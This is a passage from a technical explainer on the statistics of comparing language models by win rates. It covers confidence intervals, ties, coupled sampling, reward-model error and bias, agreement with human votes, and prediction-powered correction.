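| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The floor of 1.0 is $\sqrt{0.05/500}$. Most of the gain comes from the first few responses.

Adding prompts lowers both parts, so it usually helps more than adding responses per prompt. In this example, 2,000 responses per generator give a standard error of 1.3 points if they are spread over 500 prompts and 1.1 points if each answers a different prompt. But all-pairs comparison uses every response more than once, which can make extra responses per prompt more useful than extra prompts. Under the same approximation, two responses to each of $N/2$ prompts give a smaller standard error than one response to each of $N$ prompts when $V_b$ is less than a sixth of $V_w$. Extra responses are the only option when a test set has a fixed number of prompts.

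*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the noise from drawing questions and the noise from drawing answers for more than 100,000 pairs of language models, on tests with right and wrong answers. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, answer noise was usually larger than question noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from questions was typically less than half of that from answers. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2. The total stayed about the same, so lowering the temperature mainly moved variance into question noise, which extra responses cannot reduce. These results are for differences in correctness, and the split may be different for rewards. Estimating the split for a particular comparison takes at least two responses per prompt from each generator.

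The overall standard error is the standard deviation of the $N$ values $\hat p_i$ divided by $\sqrt N$. Computing it doesn't require separating the between-prompt and within-prompt parts of the variance, because the variance of the $\hat p_i$ already includes both. For the same reason, that variance is not an estimate of $V_b$ alone.

Some evaluators instead rerun the same prompts with new random seeds and report the standard deviation of the overall results. This omits the between-prompt variance, which is correct only if the prompts in the test are the only ones that matter, as with a published list of questions for a driving test. It also measures the within-prompt variance imprecisely. In Wang's simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, the variance estimate from the five overall results was about 500 times as variable as one from the question-level results.

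*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) averages all pairs in the same way, with both hard and soft wins, to train a generative reward model. It scores the same two responses repeatedly, because a generative reward model can write a different assessment and give a different score each time. This variation is a further source of noise. A scalar reward model, run normally, gives the same text the same score.

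### Confidence intervals for small samples

The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors works well for hundreds of prompts and win rates near 50%, but it fails for small samples or extreme win rates. For example, if A wins all 15 comparisons, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same problem. It draws many new samples of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, computes the win rate of each, and takes the range of the middle 95% of those rates. If all 15 observed results are wins, every new sample is also 15 wins, so the interval contains only 100%. If the true win probability is 98%, about 74% of samples of 15 are all wins, so the bootstrap interval excludes the true value at least that often.

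The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which values of $W$ are compatible with the data, using the standard error that each candidate value would imply. With $\hat W$ as the observed win rate and $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat W+\frac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat W(1-\hat W)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}.$$

For 15 wins out of 15, this gives 80% to 100%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested these methods in simulations for evalstats, a software package for analysing small AI evaluations. The binary simulations used twelve true success rates from 2% to 98%. The table shows coverage, which is how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true rate.

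| Method | 15 items | 100 items | All sizes | Worst case | Real benchmark data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% | 82.5% | 16.6% | 91.0% |
| Plus or minus 1.96 standard errors | 69.1% | 91.3% | 82.6% | 16.6% | 90.6% |

Most of the failures occurred at extreme success rates, which is why the bootstrap did better on results sampled from real benchmarks. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. For a win rate of 55% on 805 prompts, the Wilson interval and the simple one differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the choice matters mainly for small categories of prompts and lopsided comparisons.

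Wilson's formula assumes that every result is 0 or 1, but soft wins and all-pairs averages can fall in between. For such scores, Arawjo recommends computing a t interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back. This interval had 95.1% coverage in the simulations, compared with 90.7% for the bootstrap.

### Comparisons that share responses or prompts

The binomial formula, $\sqrt{W(1-W)/N}$, holds only for independent comparisons, so it gives the wrong standard error when comparisons share prompts or responses. The most serious mistake is to treat all $k^2$ pairs of responses to each prompt as independent. With 500 prompts and four responses per generator, there are 8,000 comparisons, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points. The correct figure in the earlier example was 1.3 points.

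Related prompts cause a similar error. Suppose a test of 805 prompts consists of 161 groups of five, such as rephrasings of one question, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then $1+4\times0.3 = 2.2$ times what the formula gives. The test is only as precise as one with about 366 independent prompts, and the correct interval is about 48% wider. Averaging the results within each group and computing the standard error from the 161 averages corrects the error. Wang did not correct his measurements for such clusters, though he says the correction could matter.

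Testing two generators on the same prompts can also make their comparison more precise. Suppose generator C beats a baseline on 60% of 805 prompts and generator D beats the same baseline responses on 56%. If the two win rates are treated as independent, their difference of 4 points has a standard error of 2.5 points. The lead is then only 1.6 standard errors, too small to separate the generators. But C and D probably succeed and fail on many of the same prompts. If C alone beats the baseline on 12% of prompts and D alone does on 8%, the variance of the difference on one prompt is $0.20-0.04^2 = 0.198$. The standard error falls to 1.6 points, and the lead becomes 2.5 standard errors. For small samples of such paired results, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which covered the true difference 97.9% of the time in simulations that included very lopsided results, compared with 78.1%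 for the bootstrap.

Two generators whose error bars overlap on a leaderboard are not necessarily tied. Wang points out that one error bar per model cannot serve for every comparison, because the estimated difference between two similar models may be much less noisy than the estimated difference between either model and the baseline.

A large table of win rates can show significant differences by chance alone. The 24 language models in *CHARM* form 276 pairs, and if all 24 were equally good, about 14 pairs would on average differ significantly at the 5% level. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for small samples, which widens every interval so that all of them contain their true win rates with 95% probability. For 276 pairs, it raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to about 3.74. With 805 prompts, the half-width of the interval for a win rate near 50% grows from 3.5 to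 6.6 percentage points.

### Ties and shared random numbers

If a proportion $t$ of comparisons are ties and each counts as half a win, the variance of one comparison falls from $W(1-W)$ to

$$W(1-W)-\frac{t}{4}.$$

The binomial formula then overestimates the sampling error, and the standard deviation of the observed scores gives the correct figure. Some published win rates give ties no credit, and this can change which generator comes first.

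*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small example. Three language models answer two prompts, each with one preferred response and one worse one. Their chances of giving the preferred response are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.50 on one prompt, and 1.00, 0.90 and 0.89 on the other. The table gives each model's average result against the other two. The first two columns of win rates count only strict wins, and the half-credit column is calculated from the same probabilities.

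| Model | Accuracy | Strict wins, independent sampling | Strict wins, coupled sampling | Half credit for ties, either sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 15.45% | 5.25% | 50.375% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 15.675% | 2.25% | 49.625% |
| 3 | 69.5% | 16.225% | 3.00% | 50.000% |

Under independent sampling, model 1 has the fewest strict wins even though it is the most accurate. It always gives the preferred response on the easier prompt, so it never loses there, but it usually ties because the other models nearly always give that response too. The strict win rate does not reflect the losses it avoids. Across both prompts, model 1 wins 15.45% of comparisons and loses 14.7%, whereas model 3 wins and loses equally often. Counting ties as half a win accounts for losses and ranks the models by accuracy. These are exact probabilities, so a larger sample would not correct the ranking by strict wins.

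In coupled sampling, the models share the random numbers used to pick each token, which is a word or part of a word. In the version that Corvelo Benz and colleagues used, the sampling program adds a random number to the log-probability of each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. Normally each model gets its own random numbers. If two models get the same ones, they tend to pick the same token whenever their probabilities are similar, and two identical models give identical responses. This works directly only if the models have a common set of tokens.

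Coupling greatly reduces the number of responses needed to compare similar models. It leaves the expected difference in accuracy unchanged but makes the models succeed and fail together, so the difference varies less. In tests on multiple-choice questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same error when comparing Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and up to 75% fewer for more similar models. The tie formula shows that coupling can also reduce the variance of win-rate comparisons. When models 1 and 3 answer the harder prompt in the example, coupling raises the share of ties from 50% to 90%. Model 1's half-credit win probability stays at 45%, while the variance of one comparison falls from 0.1225 to 0.0225.

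When only two scores are possible, the half-credit win probability depends only on each model's success rate, so coupling cannot change it. Coupling can change it when there are more possible scores. Suppose A and B each score 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Independent sampling gives a win probability of 50%, but if shared random numbers paired A's 2 with B's 1, A's 3 with B's 2 and A's 1 with B's 3, A would win two-thirds of the time. $W(A,B)$ is defined here for independent responses, so a coupled win rate may estimate a different quantity even if ties are handled correctly. Coupling does not change the mean margin, because that is just the difference between the two models' average scores.

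The effect also appears on real prompts. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had six versions of Llama answer 500 questions from Chatbot Arena with ten random seeds each, and GPT-4o judged the answers, with ties allowed. Two of the versions were the 8-billion-parameter model and a copy of it compressed to 8 bits per weight. Under independent sampling, their average strict win rates were 38.6% and 38.3%, too close to separate. Under coupled sampling, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and only the uncompressed model ranked first. Ties between these two rose by 24%. With a scalar reward model, most exact ties come from identical responses, so the tie rule matters most for short answers, low temperatures and coupled sampling.

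### Near-ties and error in the rewards

Many nonzero margins are too small to show reliably which response is better. A margin of 0.02 counts as a full hard win, even though a reward model trained on a slightly different set of human choices might have reversed it. This estimation error does not average out over prompts, because the same reward model scores all of them.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, put a confidence interval on each margin. Their reward is a weighted sum of 2,048 features that a fixed language model computes from the prompt and response. They estimated the weights from the choices of annotators in many countries, allowing some annotators to be more reliable than others. Statistical theory then gives the uncertainty of the weights, and from it a variance $v_a$ for the reward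 of A's response and $v_b$ for B's. The 95% interval for the margin $m$ is

$$m\pm1.96\sqrt{v_a+v_b}.$$

A wins if the interval lies above zero, and B wins if it lies below. If the interval includes zero, the comparison is a tie and counts as half a win.

Liu and colleagues tried this on two open chat models, Zephyr and Dolly, with one response each to 805 prompts. For a request to review a science fiction film, Zephyr scored 0.494 and Dolly 0.472. The hard rule would have given Zephyr the win, but the interval ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so the result was a tie. For a cocktail recipe, the interval ran from 0.384 to 2.708, and Zephyr won. Over all prompts, Zephyr's win rate was 50.373%, so it had only six more wins than losses. They present the comparison as an illustration and do not claim that either model is better.

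That percentage is hard to interpret without the number of ties. Six wins, no losses and 799 ties would give 50.373% with a standard error of 0.15 points, so Zephyr's lead of 0.373 points over 50% would be 2.5 standard errors. 405 wins, 399 losses and one tie would give the same percentage, but with a standard error of 1.8 points, so the lead would be well within chance. Counting uncertain comparisons as ties also pulls the win rate towards 50%. If 80% of comparisons become ties and A wins 90% of the others, the reported win rate is 58%. A result near 50% may therefore reflect an uncertain reward model rather than two equal generators. Separate counts of wins, losses and ties would distinguish the two cases.

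The intervals may also be too wide. Liu and colleagues add the two variances, reasoning that the responses are independent because they come from different language models. But both rewards use the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated. The variance of the margin should be $v_a+v_b-2c_{ab}$, where $c_{ab}$ is the covariance of the errors. Two answers to one prompt often have similar features, which makes the covariance positive and the correct interval narrower, so some ties would become wins or losses. The intervals account for the limited number of human choices, but not for any error from assuming that the reward is a weighted sum.

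Even precisely estimated rewards can differ between equally good responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this oversensitivity. One of its prompts is to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer.

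They measure the problem with two probabilities. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two responses scores higher by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and specificity is the chance that two equally good responses score within $\varepsilon$ of each other. They tested four reward models on a part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark where prompts can have several correct answers. They put the rewards for each prompt on a common scale and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.10. Discriminative ability was between 93% and 99%, but specificity was only between 35% and 45%. The test treats all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad, which may make the reward models look somewhat worse than they are. Even so, a reward model can do well on ordinary accuracy tests and still score most pairs of equally good responses more than $\varepsilon$ apart.

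Small differences that favour A and B equally often add noise, but equally good generators still average a 50% win rate. Small differences bias the win rate when they come from a habit of one generator. Suppose 60% of prompts get equally good responses, the reward model prefers A's style on 80% of those, and the two generators split the other prompts evenly. A's win rate is then 68%, although neither generator is better. Using more prompts does not remove this bias, and correcting it takes human labels.

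A simple remedy is a tie threshold, which counts any margin of size $\varepsilon$ or less as half a win. In the five-margin example, a threshold of 0.15 turns A's two wins by 0.1 into ties and lowers its hard win rate from 80% to 60%. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.35 lower it to 50% and 40%. The threshold can change which model wins, so researchers should choose it before they see the results.

A higher threshold also discards real differences. Viswanathan and colleagues work out the trade-off for a simple case in which responses have distinct levels of quality and the reward adds uniform noise just small enough never to reverse two levels. With $\varepsilon$ measured in units of the reward gap between neighbouring levels,

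$$\text{discriminative ability}=1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2},\qquad \text{specificity}=\varepsilon(2-\varepsilon).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$, the reward model orders every unequal pair correctly but never labels an equal pair a tie. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it labels 75% of equal pairs as ties, but also mislabels 12.5% of pairs from neighbouring levels as ties.

Their own method groups responses with similar rewards and gives each group one score. To judge which rewards are close enough, they score every response four times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units each time, and measure uncertainty by the spread of the four scores. On the RewardBench 2 test, this raised the specificity of Skywork V1 from 42% to 53% and lowered its discriminative ability from 99% to 97%. For the reward model GRM, specificity rose more, from 41% to 79%, but discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%.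 They designed the method for training language models and did not test it on win rates.

Unlike the hard rule, a threshold also gives results that change when the rewards are rescaled. Viswanathan and colleagues treated a reward difference of 10 as negligible for Skywork V1, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for a third reward model, ArmoRM, and they chose these values using only 13 handwritten prompts. A threshold of 0.1 would leave Skywork's hard wins almost unchanged but turn many of ArmoRM's into ties.

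## Comparisons with human votes

Drawing more prompts brings a win rate closer to the reward model's win probability, but not to the one human voters would give. Researchers need comparisons that people have already voted on to measure the gap between these two probabilities.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues built such a test, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), in 2024 from the 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes described earlier. They sampled votes so that each of the 20 language models appeared about equally often, and removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations. The votes came from 6,120 people, and the prompts cover more than 121 languages. Because the reward models scored the same responses that the voters had read, chance variation in the sampled prompts and responses affects the scores and the votes alike.

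Frick and colleagues compared reward models with voters at three levels. Pairwise accuracy is the share of votes, excluding ties, on which the reward model scores the voter's choice higher. For the row-wise Pearson correlation, each row holds one language model's win rates against the other 19, and the correlation measures how closely the reward model's row follows the voters' row. The Spearman correlation compares only the final rankings of the 20 models. The table multiplies both correlations by 100.

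| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Row-wise Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 80.7 | 93.2 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 76.9 | 90.5 |
| Baseline that prefers the longer response | 59.8 | 32.0 | 33.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 57.2 | 47.1 | 54.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 70.0 | 95.5 |

Athene-RM-70B disagrees with a third of the votes but still ranks the 20 models almost as the voters do. Prompted judges matched individual votes only slightly more often, with GPT-4o at 67.7% and an ensemble of judges at 68.6%. Some of the disagreement must come from the voters, since two people often choose differently between the same two answers.

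Voter noise also lowers the row-wise correlation, so even a perfect reward model would not match the human win rates exactly. The 20 models form 190 pairs with about 84 votes each, which gives a human win rate near 50% a standard error of about 5.5 points.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, in the last row of the table, had the lowest accuracy of everything Frick and colleagues tested but the highest rank correlation of any reward model. The length baseline was more accurate but ranked the language models badly. A ranking depends less on how many errors a reward model makes than on which generators those errors favour.

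### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose voters prefer A's response on a share $W$ of prompts, and a reward model reverses a share $e$ of these verdicts at random, whichever generator won. A's measured win rate $M$ then consists of the wins that survive and the losses that turn into wins:

$$M=(1-e)W+e(1-W)=e+(1-2e)W.$$

With $e = 0.33$, about the rate at which Athene-RM-70B disagrees with voters, a true win probability of 70% is measured as 57%, and 90% as 64%. The order of any two generators stays the same as long as $e$ is below one half, but every lead over 50% shrinks to about a third of its true size. In the 70% case, A's lead falls from 147 Elo points to 48. Detecting a small lead takes almost nine times as many prompts as it would without errors, although each prompt costs little when no person has to vote on it.

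Agreement on rankings can be much higher than agreement on single pairs because each ranking position depends on hundreds of verdicts, and random errors push all the win rates towards 50% by the same rule.

Neither correlation in the PPE table is affected by the shrinkage. Spearman correlation depends only on order, and Pearson correlation doesn't change when every value is shifted or scaled by the same amount. A reward model with purely random errors and enough data could score nearly 100 on both while shrinking every lead to a third of its true size. High correlations therefore support a ranking, but they don't show that a model with a 57% win rate would get 57% of human votes.

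It is tempting to run the formula backwards and recover $W$ from $M$, with one minus the pairwise accuracy as $e$. This fails because accuracy mixes the reward model's errors with disagreement among people. Take two sets of prompts on which voters choose A 70% of the time:

- In one set, everyone agrees about each prompt, and A's response is better on 70% of them. A reward model that reverses 30% of the verdicts at random has an accuracy of 70% and gives A a win rate of 58%.
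- In the other set, 70% of people prefer A's response on every single prompt. A reward model that always scores A higher also has an accuracy of 70%, but it gives A a hard win rate of 100%.

Reward models with the same accuracy can therefore understate one language model's lead over another or greatly exaggerate it. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, found such exaggeration in real data. They tested eight reward models and ten prompted judges, each judge asked for its verdict in four ways, on the responses of 63 language models to 500 difficult prompts. Where Arena voters gave one model a win rate of about 80% over another, Llama-3.1-405B as a judge tended to give it more than 90%. Gera and colleagues suggest that differences between voters pull human win rates towards 50%, and that judges may also recognise strong models by superficial cues, but they could not determine how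 much each contributes.

*JuStRank* also repeats the ranking test with about three times as many language models as PPE. It uses Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The three best reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.82, 0.80 and 0.79, and the best judge scored 0.83. A tau of 0.82 means that the two rankings put about 91% of pairs in the same order. Athene-RM-70B also scored 0.82 in PPE.

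There are two reasons to discount these figures a little. Arena did not publish the prompts behind the votes, so the reward models scored answers to different, though similar, prompts. The figures also use whichever method of combining scores worked best for each scorer, which for all three of those reward models was the mean reward rather than the win rate. Prompt offsets do not affect the differences between mean rewards, because every language model answered the same 500 prompts.

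### Errors that favour one generator do not cancel

Now let the reward model make different errors for the two generators. It turns a share $e_A$ of A's true wins into losses, and a share $e_B$ of B's true wins into losses for B. A's measured win rate becomes

$$M=(1-e_A)W+e_B(1-W).$$

Suppose voters prefer A on only 45% of prompts, $e_A$ is 20% and $e_B$ is 40%. Then $M$ is 58%, so A appears clearly ahead. The reward model is right on 69% of prompts, which is a higher accuracy than Athene-RM-70B has on Arena votes.

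Scorers often overrate or underrate particular language models. Gera and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the difference between predicted and human win rates for each language model, after removing the scorers' general tendency to exaggerate. Most scorers strongly favoured Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. The bias ran the other way for GPT-4-0613, which voters ranked 27th but whose median rank among the scorers was 38th. Scorers whose bias varied more across language models also tended to produce worse rankings (correlation −0.56). *CHARM* measures a similar offset for individual reward models.

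In the most recent test on human votes, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current judges from three companies decide 4,000 Arena comparisons between nine language models, each in both orders. Before collecting the verdicts, they predicted that the judges would disagree with voters on single comparisons but agree on the ranking, with a median tau above 0.8. The judges did disagree with voters on single comparisons, with a median Cohen's kappa of only 0.22 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But the median tau was 0.67, lower than predicted, and ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

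With only nine language models, those rankings alone could not separate random errors from systematic ones, since a simulation with purely random disagreement gave similar values of tau. Splitting the results by company did separate them. GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's models 24.5 points higher against other companies' models than voters did. Claude Opus 5.5 scored them 10.1 points higher, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them 10.4 points lower. All five judges rated models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did. A judge's company therefore doesn't reliably predict its bias, and neither does its strength, since the two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small one did.

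Han and Kim also measured how many verdicts it takes to identify the generator that voters prefer, using 23 pairs in which the human win rate was at least 10 points from 50%. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite each identified it reliably on 22 pairs, while 25 human votes were enough on only 15. A single judge's verdicts are more consistent than a crowd's, so fewer are needed when they favour the same generator as the crowd. GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 of the 23 pairs at every sample size up to 100, possibly in part because its reasoning was turned off.

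Adding a second judge gives only limited protection against errors, because judges often make the same ones. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons they decided, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Some of that overlap surely comes from noise in the votes, since each comparison had only one. But Haiku and Flash-Lite also each reached one wrong conclusion about a pair of language models as a whole, and it was the same conclusion, even though the noise from single votes had largely averaged out at that level.

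A high correlation over a wide range of language models can also hide poor performance on the comparisons that developers care about most. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked 18 language models with various judges, then recomputed tau using only pairs that had similar Arena ratings but that the human votes could still separate. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, agreement fell by about 25 points for pairs within roughly 40 rating points of each other. A 40-point lead is a win probability of about 56%, which is a plausible gap between two versions of one model. Random errors alone would produce some of this drop, since they shrink a win probability of 56% to 52%. A bias of 3 percentage points towards the weaker model would then put it ahead.

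### Choosing a reward model for training is a different task

PPE also tested which of its measures predicts whether a reward model is useful for training, and found that pairwise accuracy does. Frick and colleagues sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts and scored them with nine reward models. For each prompt, they paired each reward model's highest-scoring response, as the chosen one, with another response picked at random, as the rejected one. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimization, which produced nine language models that differed only in the reward model used. Chatbot Arena visitors cast 12,190 votes on these nine models and a few unmodified Llama models.

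Accuracy on the PPE votes was the best predictor of the nine models' human ratings, while the Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no relationship with those ratings. The clearest case is Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which ranked the 20 language models better than any other reward model. The model trained on its choices got a rating of 1173, no better than the untrained Llama's 1178, while the model trained with Athene-RM-70B got 1216.

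The two tasks use different comparisons. A win rate compares responses from two generators and averages over many prompts, so random errors cancel and the main problem is bias towards one generator. In this kind of training, both responses come from the same generator, so a fixed bias towards a particular company's style has little effect. But the reward model has to tell similar responses apart, and each mistake becomes a training example. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes the same distinction for judges. Overall agreement can be strong because some prompts lead to better answers than others, even when the judge orders the answers to any one prompt poorly.

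Picking the best of many responses is also harder than picking the better of two. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 recent reward models on sets of four responses in different styles, one of which matched the style the prompt called for. The best result was 70% on pairs and 49% when the reward model had to score the right response above all three others. Language models constructed the labels, so these figures show how difficulty grows with the number of responses, but they don't measure agreement with human voters.

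Frick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the human ratings, but they had only nine language models, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also used only one starting model and one training method. A high place on an accuracy leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a reward model's win rates will match human ones. It is better to compare the two directly, using language models similar to those under study.

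### Calibrating margins to human votes

Researchers can use a few hundred human votes to correct a reward model's win rate, as well as to check the model. The correction is useful because votes alone are often too few. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, cite Arena's mathematics leaderboard of October 2026, where the votes were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model.

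Suppose a reward model gives A a win rate of 60% on 5,000 prompts. People then vote on 400 further prompts drawn at random from the same source, with these results:

| | People chose A | People chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scored A higher | 166 | 78 | 244 |
| Reward model scored B higher | 42 | 114 | 156 |
| Total | 208 | 192 | 400 |

On the labelled prompts, people gave A 52% and the reward model gave it 61%. They agreed on 280 prompts, or 70%.

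One way to correct the 60% is to estimate how often people would choose A. People chose A 68% of the time when the reward model scored A higher, and 27% of the time when it scored B higher. Applying these rates to the 5,000 prompts gives A $0.60\times0.68+0.40\times0.27$, or about 52%, of the votes.

This version uses only the sign of the margin. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) sets out the general method. Let $m(z)$ be the chance that A wins the human comparison when the margin is $z$. The researcher estimates $m$ from the labelled prompts, applies it to the margin on every unlabelled prompt, and averages the results. If $m$ is right for those prompts, the average equals the human win probability, because averaging a conditional probability over all margins gives the overall probability.

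Sood suggests a logistic curve, $m(z)=\sigma(\beta z)$, with one parameter, $\beta$, to estimate. The soft win rate is the special case $\beta=1$. If the estimate from the labelled votes is $\beta=0.5$, a margin of 2 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the human vote, compared with 88% under the Bradley–Terry formula.

The curve always passes through 50% at a margin of zero, so it can correct margins that are too large or too small but not a bias towards one generator. If the reward model adds 1 to all of A's rewards because of A's formatting, two equally good responses have a margin of 1, and the curve gives A a win probability above 50%. Adding an offset, $\sigma(\alpha+\beta z)$, removes a constant bias like this. The offset is specific to this pair of generators, and swapping A and B changes its sign.

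A standard error that treats the fitted curve as exact makes the interval too narrow, because with 5,000 prompts most of the uncertainty comes from the 400 votes used to fit the curve. Sood recommends refitting the curve on subsets of the labelled data and including the resulting variation in the standard error.

The evidence for the method so far is mostly mathematical. Sood's data contain no human votes. GPT-4.1-nano supplied the scores, and GPT-5 served as the "oracle" that defined the truth. Sood reports that the sign of the score difference matched the oracle on 73.6% of untied pairs, but those pairs combine answers to different prompts. Only 49 comparisons used the same prompt. GPT-4.1-nano tied on 23 of them and agreed with the oracle on 22 of the other 26. It agreed on all 18 untied comparisons involving a deliberately unhelpful model, but on only four of the eight involving the other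 two models, which is no better than chance.

Another approach is to train the scorer to predict how people's votes split. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tuned judges on the distribution of human preferences. After fine-tuning, their predictions of the human win rate between two versions of Google's Gemma on 900 prompts were closer to the actual votes.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction leaves the margins alone and measures the reward model's average error directly. Statisticians call it *prediction-powered inference*, and Sargent and colleagues trace it to work by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. Let $\bar r_N$ be the reward model's win rate on $N$ unlabelled prompts, and let $\bar h_n$ and $\bar r_n$ be the human and reward-model win rates on $n$ labelled ones. The plain version adds the average difference between people and the reward model:

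$$\hat W=\bar r_N+(\bar h_n-\bar r_n).$$

In the example, this gives 60% + (52% − 61%) = 51%. Any bias in the reward model, however large, cancels because on average it affects $\bar r_N$ and $\bar r_n$ equally. This only requires that both sets of prompts come from the same source.

An unbiased estimate can still be a noisy one. The difference between a human verdict and the reward model's is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't. They disagree on 30% of prompts and the mean difference is −0.09, so its variance is $0.30-0.09^2=0.292$. The standard error is

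$$\sqrt{\frac{0.292}{400}+\frac{0.24}{5000}}=2.8\text{ points}.$$

The 400 human votes alone have a standard error of 2.5 points. Adding 5,000 reward-model comparisons has made the estimate worse.

When the win rate is near 50%, the plain correction helps only if people and the reward model agree on more than about 75% of prompts. With many unlabelled prompts, the variance per labelled prompt is roughly the share of prompts on which they disagree, and this must be below 0.25, the variance of a human vote. None of the reward models in PPE came close to 75% agreement with Arena votes.

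The remedy is to use only part of the reward model's information. Multiplying its contribution by a weight $\lambda$ gives

$$\hat W_\lambda=\bar h_n+\lambda(\bar r_N-\bar r_n).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the human win rate, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the plain correction. The weight with the smallest variance is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,r)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(r)},$$

where $h$ and $r$ are the human and reward-model scores of one comparison. In the example, the covariance is $0.415-0.52\times0.61=0.098$ and the variance of $r$ is 0.238, so the weight is 0.38. The estimate becomes 51.6%, with a standard error of 2.3 points. Calibration by sign gave almost the same number, and this is no accident. When the reward model's score takes only two values and there are many unlabelled prompts, the two methods are algebraically the same.

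The 5,000 reward-model comparisons reduce the standard error only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.3 points. Reaching the same precision with human votes alone would take about 470 votes, so the reward model saves about 70. Scoring another 50,000 prompts would hardly help, because reward-model scores can reduce the variance by at most a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and reward-model scores. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.16.

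Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured this share on real votes, using soft wins for $r$. They averaged over pairs of language models with at least 100 human labels each:

| Scorer | Labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Labels saved, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
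| GPT-4 as a judge | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

The fine-tuning used votes from the same test on other language models and left out the one under evaluation, so the gain carried over to a generator that was new to the reward model. When Zhou and colleagues resampled the data many times, the savings in human labels matched the prediction from $\rho^2$ almost exactly. As they added human labels, the error of the corrected win rate approached zero, while the error of the fine-tuned Skywork model's uncorrected win rate stayed high.

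Savings of 8% to 25% are small compared with replacing voters entirely, and theoretical results make very large savings unlikely for frontier models. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no more accurate than the models it evaluates cannot save more than half of the true labels. Still, a developer who already has 400 votes loses almost nothing by using the weighted correction, because if the reward model is useless, the estimated weight will be close to zero and the result will be close to the human win rate.

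### When a correction does not transfer

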